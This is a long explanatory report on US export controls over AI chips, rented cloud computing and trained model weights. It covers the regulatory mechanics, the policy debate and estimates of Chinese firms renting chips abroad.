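# Export controls on cloud computing and trained AI models as a complement to domestic AI regulation

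## Export controls, cloud computing and model weights: the basic terms

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which the US regulations (as hosted by CustomsMobile) define as items that have civil uses and can also be used for terrorism, military purposes or weapons of mass destruction. Since 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence. Officials, legislators and researchers now disagree about whether the same kind of law can and should cover computing power rented over the internet and AI models that have already been trained.

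Supporters present such controls as a complement to domestic AI regulation. Domestic rules bind the developers and users within a country's reach. A foreign military unit or criminal group can ignore those rules and still rent the country's computers or obtain its models. Supporters want to stop particular dangerous uses, such as weapons design, and to slow a rival country's AI industry, whatever its firms are building. These two aims often appear in the same speech or bill. The United States has written most of the law in this area, so the debate largely uses American legal terms.

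### How a model comes to exist, and what a foreigner could obtain

A large AI model starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer feeds it text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. Repeating this enough times takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. These chips are the advanced semiconductors in the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes them as high-performance processors for training and running AI models.

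A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, the weights and the model's architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) together make up the entire working model. The weights are stored as files. To use the model, someone loads the files onto chips and sends in a question, or prompt, and the chips compute an answer, a step called inference. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's involvement, and can also train it further to change how it behaves.

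A foreign actor could therefore try to obtain four different things, and they leave the supplier with very different amounts of control.

| What the actor obtains | What it then has | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware in its own building | Little, once the chips arrive |
| Rented computing power | Use of chips in another company's data centre | Check who the customer is; close the account |
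| Model weights | Files that run on any sufficient hardware | Almost nothing; nobody can recall a copy |
| Answers from a running model | Text, code or images, one reply at a time | Refuse requests; monitor use; close the account |

An actor can partly convert one of these into another. A customer can train a new model on rented computing power, then download and keep the weights. Weights are useless without chips to run them on. Someone who collects a very large number of a model's answers can train a second model to imitate it, a technique called distillation, even though the answers do not contain the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek have done this to its systems.

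### Kinds of cloud service

"Remote access" is the usual term for using chips, software or a model over a network without receiving the hardware or the files. Cloud companies sell it in three forms, and lawmakers have borrowed the definitions of these forms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and brings its own software. An AI laboratory that rents two thousand chips in a foreign data centre and trains a model there with its own code is buying IaaS. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider runs both the machines and the training software, and the customer might only upload a dataset and choose some settings to get a customised model back. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished program that people use over the internet, such as a chatbot in a web browser. API access, where a customer's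 own program sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers, normally counts as SaaS.

The boundaries between types of cloud service affect what a bill covers. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS found that the Senate text of a pending bill on the subject covered only IaaS. That text would apply to a company that trained a model on rented bare machines, but not if the company used a managed platform. The version the House of Representatives passed seems broad enough to include SaaS, and therefore access to AI models.

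### Measuring a training run and measuring a chip

Two quantities appear throughout AI regulation, and they are easy to confuse because both count arithmetic.

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total number of calculations used to train a model. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a rate that describes a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, defines it in a technical note to the control-list entry for AI chips as the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. In November 2026, BIS adopted a limit of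 12 million aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

The total number of operations depends on how long the chips run as well as on their rate. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million whether they run for an afternoon or a year. At full speed, they would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days and twice that in 200, though real training runs reach only a fraction of peak speed. A cap on TPP therefore limits how fast a customer can train, but the customer can still reach a large FLOP total by training for longer. A FLOP threshold applies to the total computation in a finished piece of work, regardless of which machines did it.

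Regulators had reason to prefer rates long before AI, because a customs officer or a laboratory can check a machine's speed before it leaves the country. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* changed the measure for computers from one rate, millions of theoretical operations per second, to another, weighted teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second).

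### How a US export control is built

The system's governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), authorises the government to keep a list of controlled items, require licences and prohibit unlicensed exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it may change without first asking the public for comment. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, only the Commerce Department enforces ECRA and the EAR and investigates violations of them.

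An exporter first determines whether the regulations apply, then whether any of ten general prohibitions forbids the transaction without a licence, then whether an exception removes the need for a licence, and finally what documents to file and keep. This order follows the table of contents of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Interactive EAR*.

The regulations apply to an item if it is "subject to the EAR". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that phrase covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin anywhere in the world, and many foreign products that contain controlled US parts. Those foreign products are usually covered if the controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of their value, or 10 per cent for the most heavily embargoed destinations, though for some sensitive goods any share is enough.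 Information and software published without restrictions are not covered, with a few exceptions. Even ordinary goods in the United States, such as pencils, are subject to the EAR, but this does not mean that they need a licence.

The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, and computers that contain them are under 4A090. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original 3A090 criteria with two simpler paragraphs. The list also briefly had an entry for model weights, 4E091, which BIS never enforced and removed in November 2026. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

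Whether a listed item needs a licence can depend on its destination, recipient, end user and end use, according to guidance for researchers from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's compliance office. Destination is the simplest test. Advanced chips need a licence for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and, since 19 November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Group D:5 lists the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For the five added countries, BIS exempts chips going to companies headquartered in the US if the exporter files certain reports.

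A control can also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even when the company takes delivery elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this covers foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that companies had become unsure about the requirement after BIS stopped enforcing a later rule. End-use controls depend on what the item is for, with weapons programmes and military intelligence as the main cases, and can apply to items that are not on the list. A 2023 analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds controls on "US persons", which restrict what American citizens, residents and companies may do to support certain activities.

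When a licence is necessary, the applicant can learn roughly what to expect from the published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review falls between the two.

### What counts as an export

The legal meaning of "export" is broader than the ordinary one of sending something out of the country. Under the EAR, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including emailing a controlled design to Munich. Sending the design on from Germany to India is a reexport. Giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within Germany is a transfer (in-country). Each can require its own licence.

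A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. The law treats it as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A release occurs when the person's inspection of an item, or a spoken or written exchange, reveals the technology. Sharing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is not a deemed export.

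BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. These letters take effect without public rulemaking, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes the method as confidential. The Commerce Department used one on 12 June 2026 to require a licence for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that have never been in the United States, which can include a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan straight to a customer in Dubai. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but chip designers use American software and the factories use American equipment. Under the version of the rule for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is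 such a product. BIS applies this version to chips going anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster reports that it kept that worldwide scope in November 2026.

### One shipment of chips, step by step

Suppose Nvidia wants to send 2,000 H200 chips from the United States to a cloud company in Shenzhen. The chips are in the United States, so they are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is 3A090. Chips with that classification need a licence for export to China, which is in Country Group D:5.

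Until January 2026 the application would have faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A dealer in a third country who wanted to send the same chips on to Shenzhen would still face a presumption of denial.

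Nvidia files the application through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. It must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that the combined TPP of H200s going to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the TPP of those it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If it had shipped 400,000 H200s to those American customers, it could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. Nvidia must also certify that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use and that no party to the deal is on a prohibited list.

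The Shenzhen company must also describe its physical security and its know-your-customer procedures, which are its checks on who is renting from it. Nvidia passes these descriptions to BIS with a list of the intended IaaS customers that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If the company rents out the chips, Nvidia must verify that the company will not give weights trained on them to any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

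BIS and the other reviewing agencies then decide. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under the new policy, since firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

Even with a licence, Nvidia cannot ship the chips until a laboratory has tested a sample from the shipment on US territory and certified that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal. Nvidia sends the certificate to BIS, files the export data and keeps its records for five years. The Shenzhen company needs new permission if it later sells the chips to a firm in Beijing, which is a transfer (in-country), or ships them to Moscow, which is a reexport.

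At each stage officials can check something definite, such as the chip's speed, the buyer's address or the shipping date. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this to the legal definition of "export", which dates from a time when goods were physically shipped and equipment sat on its owner's premises. BIS attaches even the conditions on remote customers and trained weights to a hardware shipment. If the 2,000 chips stay in a data centre in Virginia and the Shenzhen company logs in remotely, there is no shipment to attach those conditions to, and lawyers dispute whether anyone has exported anything.

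## The argument that domestic AI rules leave a gap abroad

The Shenzhen company that rents chips in Virginia may need no export licence, and most AI regulation does not cover it either. Supporters of new export controls want to close this gap. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI models can do serious harm in the hands of a hostile military or a criminal group.
2. A country's AI rules bind developers and deployers (those who put models into use) within its jurisdiction, so they do not bind these actors.
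3. These actors depend on computing power or models from countries that have such rules.
4. Those countries can enforce control of what they supply.
5. The harm that control prevents exceeds its cost.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, and a premise can hold for one actor but not another. For example, one that holds for a ransomware gang may fail for an army that can build its own data centres.

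### What each premise needs

Premise 1 holds only if a model gives an attacker something that would be harder to get from a textbook, a specialist or another model. Some early evidence came from specialised tools. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described one experiment in a submission to the White House, *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*. Researchers took MegaSyn, a program that searches for medicinal molecules, and reversed its goal so that it looked for molecules that harm the nervous system. It found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. Turning a candidate molecule into a weapon would still take much more work. The submission also notes that a new model may add little risk if existing models can already do the same thing.

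By 2026 officials were more worried about hacking. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Even opponents of that decision accept premise 1. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that such a model could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

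Premise 3 holds only if the foreign actor lacks a good substitute. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies US competition with China, argues that China's weakness in chipmaking equipment has left it dependent on foreign cloud computing. That is plausible for a company training a leading model from scratch, which needs thousands of chips for months, but much less so for a group that only wants to adapt a published model, because such a group can use whatever chips it has. Scharre (2024) reports in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that producing an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for download, took 19 hours of training at marginal cost.

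Whether premise 4 holds depends on which input is controlled. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them easily, while chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Rented computing power keeps some of hardware's advantages for control. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a cloud company can close an account at any time and measures each customer's use for billing. But the company still has to know who the customer is, and Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, lists several ways to hide this, including shell companies, virtual private networks and splitting one training run across several data centres.

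Evaluating premise 5 requires an estimate of how long a control would delay the harm and what that delay is worth. Scharre expects limits on computing power to slow the spread of AI capabilities without stopping it. He projected that by 2027 an actor restricted to older chips would pay about ten times as much to train a given model, if the controls worked perfectly and the technical threshold stayed where it was in 2024. Better algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight or nine months. At that rate, they would offset a tenfold cost increase in about 28 months, which fits Scharre's estimate that restricted actors would trail the leading models by two to three years. The United States has since opened a route for China to buy the H200 chip, which would reduce the cost gap.

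A two-year delay could be very valuable if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. If nobody uses the time, the control only postpones the harm, and the damage it does to trade and diplomacy is harder to justify.

### Whom the current laws bind

Premise 2 is a legal claim, so it can be checked against a case. Suppose an army research institute in a country under a US arms embargo rents 2,000 H100 chips abroad through an ordinary commercial account. It spends 100 days training a model to plan cyberattacks and keeps the model for its own use. The table gives the status of five sets of rules, as Graylin and Rosenwasser reported it in July 2026.

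| Rules | Status | Whom they bind | Would they reach the institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based | No; it places nothing on the market |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | No; its training run is too small |
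| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | Large developers of frontier models with a link to New York | Not in practice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in May 2026 | AI developers, who must report incidents | Not in practice |
| Federal pre-release review, June 2026 | Voluntary | Nobody; developers may take part | No |

The EU AI Act has the widest reach. A Chinese or American company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has to comply, and providers of the most capable models must also assess risks, conduct adversarial testing and report incidents. But a foreign institute that does not offer its model to others is not a provider on the EU market, even if the chips it rents are in Frankfurt. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

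The institute's training run would also fall below the main size thresholds. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it would use about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The same chips would need about four years to reach California's threshold.

New York comes closest to covering the institute. The text its legislature passed in 2025 applied to models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, which could include a large enough training run in a New York data centre. But to enforce it, New York would have to sue an arm of a foreign government. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally protects foreign governments from suits in American courts, with exceptions such as one for commercial activity. Illinois and California would face the same obstacle, and an army institute has little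 reason to pay a state's fine.

The federal review is formally voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary it is in practice, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic after the company had shared a preview of its model and cooperated on reducing the risks.

Premise 2 therefore holds for the institute itself, but domestic law can still reach its suppliers. The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk general-purpose chatbot to assess and reduce serious risks wherever the user is, so the required safeguards also apply when a foreign criminal sends it prompts. The gap is wider for rented computing power, because the EU and California rules place no duty on a company merely for renting out chips. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers, but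 the governor vetoed it.

A domestic law could require cloud companies to check their customers, including foreign ones. If it also required them to refuse customers because of nationality, location or military ties, it would become something like an export control. Neither kind of law can reach a government that runs a model on its own machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies this limit in domestic rules on the use of models, and adds that such rules also miss foreign providers that do not sell in the country. It concludes that domestic regulation is necessary but not sufficient.

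### Where the argument came from

The idea of checking foreign cloud customers predates the current debate about AI. Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, called for identity checks to keep foreign hackers off American cloud services. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, researchers began asking whether Chinese customers who could no longer buy the chips could rent them instead.

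In May 2023, CSET advised against cutting off cloud access for entities in China generally, because this did not seem feasible and could backfire. It treated controls on particular problem actors and end uses as a separate option. In July, a House bill, H.R. 4683, proposed the broader approach of barring American companies from supporting remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. According to Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation*, the bill did not get out of committee.

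Proposals for domestic regulation appeared that same month. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published a paper on regulating "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities. Tim Fist of CNAS was one of its 24 authors. Two weeks later, Fist, Depp and Withers recommended that a federal body license the deployment of frontier models, and ideally their development, and that data centres check customers who use large amounts of computing power. They suggested a threshold of about 10²⁷ bit operations for the next generation of models, or roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 bits. A training run of that size then cost about $100 million, which only a handful of developers could afford. Fist, Depp and Withers expected the customer checks to affect far less than 1 per cent of cloud users.

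Within days, Fist also discussed export controls on the models themselves. In a comment for CNAS (2023), he wrote that there should probably be limits on how widely a developer could distribute a model that could threaten national security.

Egan and Heim appear to have been the first to state the argument in full, in October 2023. They wrote that "adversarial militaries and non-state actors of concern" could benefit from unregulated cloud access. They proposed that cloud companies verify customers above a computing threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. Export regulations could then bar cloud companies from providing large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. The customer records would also help domestic regulators find out who was training frontier models. Egan and Heim rejected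 a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would reduce American companies' market share and push China to develop its own supply.

Nobody knew how large the problem was. Fist told Baksh (2023), in *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China's Access to AI*, that customer checks were worth having "just for getting visibility". CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* again recommended against controls on American companies renting computing power to Chinese entities, partly because the October 2023 chip rule had already dealt with the route that most worried CSET, data centres that Chinese cloud companies run outside China.

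In March 2024, Scharre extended the argument to trained models. He reasoned that limits on computing power become less effective over time because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed, and that these limits would work better alongside "export controls on certain trained models".

### Complement or substitute

An export control complements domestic regulation when each prevents harm that the other would miss. Export licences do not address domestic fraud or a model that malfunctions in an American hospital, and a safety standard for American developers would not stop a foreign army from using rented chips. Egan and Heim, Scharre, and Fist and his colleagues all proposed using export controls and domestic regulation together. Massey (2025), a US Marine Corps lawyer, did the same in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, recommending federal regulation of AI models and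 tighter rules on foreign investment.

Export controls can also help domestic rules spread. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on taking part in a regulatory scheme. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) describes a related argument from supporters of tight controls, that American regulators can set precautions for much of the world's most advanced AI while American companies lead. If the United States exports large computing clusters and model weights, they argue, more countries may compete to build advanced AI, and each will have less room to test its models carefully. This argument depends on the United States regulating its own developers, because export controls alone would preserve its lead without making anyone more careful.

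The same legal tool becomes a substitute for domestic regulation when a government uses it because it lacks a domestic tool. This is tempting in the United States partly because, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains, the president has broad legal power over transactions with foreigners in a declared national emergency, while the government has limited ability to oversee AI at home through cloud companies. The June 2026 directive, which required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, worked partly as a substitute. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government had in effect taken them off the American market, even though the federal review introduced ten days earlier was voluntary.

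A rule based on users' nationality is a poor replacement for a safety rule. It lets an American criminal use a model that it denies to a Canadian hospital, and making the model safer does not free the developer from the rule unless officials agree to lift it.

### Stopping misuse and slowing a competitor

Stopping misuse and slowing a competitor can call for opposite decisions about the same customers. Suppose a Shanghai retailer wants to rent 20,000 H100 chips to train a shopping assistant, and a military laboratory wants to rent 64 to adapt a published model to find weaknesses in the software of foreign power grids.

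An official who wants to slow China's AI industry should refuse the retailer, because its new model could strengthen a major Chinese company, while the laboratory's 64 chips make almost no difference to the industry. If the goal is to prevent attacks, the official should refuse the laboratory and could safely approve the retailer, provided it really is training a shopping assistant.

A limit on computing power works well for slowing an industry, but preventing attacks would need a different rule. The retailer's order has an aggregate TPP of about 316 million and the laboratory's about 1 million, so a cap between those figures would stop the retailer and let the laboratory through, the opposite of what is needed to prevent attacks. A rule against misuse has to be based on who the customer is and what the work is for, even when the order is small. This takes much more effort per customer but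 leaves most commercial users alone.

Many proposals combine the two aims. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Egan proposes controls on the most intensive users to keep American computing power from supporting China's military modernisation, domestic surveillance and intelligence work. Such controls could catch a military programme training a large model, but would miss the 64-chip laboratory. The chip controls have the reverse problem, and Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) criticises them for applying to every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses.

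Whether it makes sense to trade away a control also depends on its aim. Tan notes that the Trump administration suspended newly expanded export rules partly in return for continued access to Chinese rare earth minerals. Such a trade may be sensible if the control protects a commercial lead and the government gets something valuable in return, but if the control is meant to keep a weapons laboratory from using a model, the danger remains after the trade.

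### The case for regulating at home first

Graylin, a technology researcher at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence budget official, published their objection on 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after the directive. They argue that American policy rests on two mistaken beliefs: that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best AI to others, and that it cannot regulate at home because China will not.

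They cite the chip controls as evidence against denying access. They write that after three years of restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and Chinese developers had built cheaper models and given them away. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In 2026, they accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among its top models. They argue that the controls may have accelerated this by forcing China to become self-sufficient.

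Graylin and Rosenwasser think that controls on running models are worse, because hundreds of millions of people depend on these services. Washington showed other countries that access could disappear overnight and that relying on American AI was risky. The next day, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for download and advertised that no border could cut users off. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but they expect the loss of trust to last. They add that a ban on foreign nationals excludes many of the people who build the models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born.

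Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already regulates AI. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Every public-facing service must pass a security assessment before release, and more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. China also discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, even though it outperforms the domestic chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that China does not put the AI race above every other goal. They conclude that the United States could regulate its own industry without falling behind. They want the United States to keep its models open to the world, govern them at home and cooperate with other countries on shared risks.

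Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenRouter's figures measure popularity on one service, and a model can be popular because it is cheap. Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the release shows that a competitor saw a marketing opportunity, but it is little evidence that the directive helped China's technology. The narrowing gap is also an uncertain test of whether denying access works, because Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. Tan reports that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite, seems to have trained its most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. China's progress may therefore reflect this loophole in the controls. Closing it might still have failed, since China might have built its own chips faster.

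A supporter of narrow controls can accept much of Graylin and Rosenwasser's case. Most of it concerns the attempt to keep a national lead, and the reason for banning chip rentals to weapons laboratories does not depend on that lead lasting. Stronger domestic regulation would not cover those laboratories. The Chinese security assessments that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe apply to public-facing services, so an army institute that trains a model for its own use falls outside them, as it does the American and European rules. The institute would still be free to rent chips even if the United States and China both followed their advice.

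Their objection is hardest to answer when a model that anyone can download already has a dangerous ability. A licence requirement might still keep an attacker from getting the chips to run that model on a large scale, but it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

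## What foreign militaries, companies and criminals have obtained so far

Premise 3 is that hostile actors depend on computing power or models from countries that regulate AI. The public evidence for this is uneven. Journalists and researchers have documented large rentals of American-designed chips, almost all by Chinese companies with ordinary commercial products. They have found much less about armed forces, and their findings about criminals concern models rather than chips.

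### Companies that rent chips abroad

The best-documented rental is a small one by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. It uses 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a data centre in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* relays the details from a Wall Street Journal investigation. Aivres, a server maker based in the United States, found INF Tech as a customer, and the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat then bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly sat in on the negotiations. INF Tech, Fudan and Indosat were not on the Entity List, and lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal. INF Tech said it does no military research.

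Tan judges the cluster big enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. It may be too small for the largest American training runs, but at the same efficiency it could repeat the training of V3, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, in about three weeks. DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as the H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts each Blackwell as roughly 2.5 H100s, so INF Tech's cluster of 2,304 Blackwells equals about 5,800 H100s.

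Tencent's reported deal is larger and less certain. Tan describes it as a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200 chips, a Blackwell model. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reports that Tencent has contracts with the provider, Datasection, through a third party for only "a significant portion" of the 15,000. According to Asianet Newsable, Barron's relied on one unnamed person. Datasection's chief executive told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no."

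Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The companies usually lease space in data centres owned and run by non-Chinese firms. They must still do some work in China, because Chinese rules bar them from moving private data out of the country to customise a model for a local client. DeepSeek was an exception and trained inside China, but it had built up a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans.

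Chinese companies sought larger numbers of chips in 2026. Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle called off the deal in early November after American officials objected, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to place 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

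The White House said that Moonshot, a smaller laboratory that makes the Kimi models, had used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. China's embassy called the accusations against the company entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot has since discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe, mainly to serve users, though it also asked about training.

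These cases show that Chinese companies use foreign computing power, and the best evidence on whether they depend on it is their reaction to losing it. After BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports both statements. Executives would have little reason to tell investors this if they had a good substitute ready.

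The dependence may not last. The same article cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. The forecast may be too optimistic, because the article also describes limited factory capacity and trouble making the memory these processors need.

### Estimating the total

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Researchers have worked from press reports, tender documents and company accounts. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) and ChinaTalk estimated the total rented, while *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated how many chips smugglers had brought into China. All three convert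 chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | Rented | About 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Rented | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Rented, in clusters large enough for advanced training | About 1.2 million | Described as illustrative |
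| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

King's upper figure starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and further deductions bring the total to 9 million. This is the entire rental market, so Chinese firms could rent that much only if no one else rented any. Her lower figure counts the rentals by Chinese companies that are known from published reports. She thinks the true amount is probably close to this lower figure, if the reports are accurate.

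ChinaTalk's April figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range was narrow because the number of chips is public. The most uncertain size was that of a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The simulation picked a random value from every range, combined them, and repeated this many times to produce a set of results, of which the median is the middle one.

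The multiplier is a guess, and the simulation cannot correct it if it is wrong, but some allowance is clearly necessary. *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution*, in The Asia Business Daily, cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal report on brokers who used bitcoin payments to hide the identities of Chinese renters. One broker had persuaded investors to set up 300 servers with H100 chips in Australia, which then processed work for a company in Beijing.

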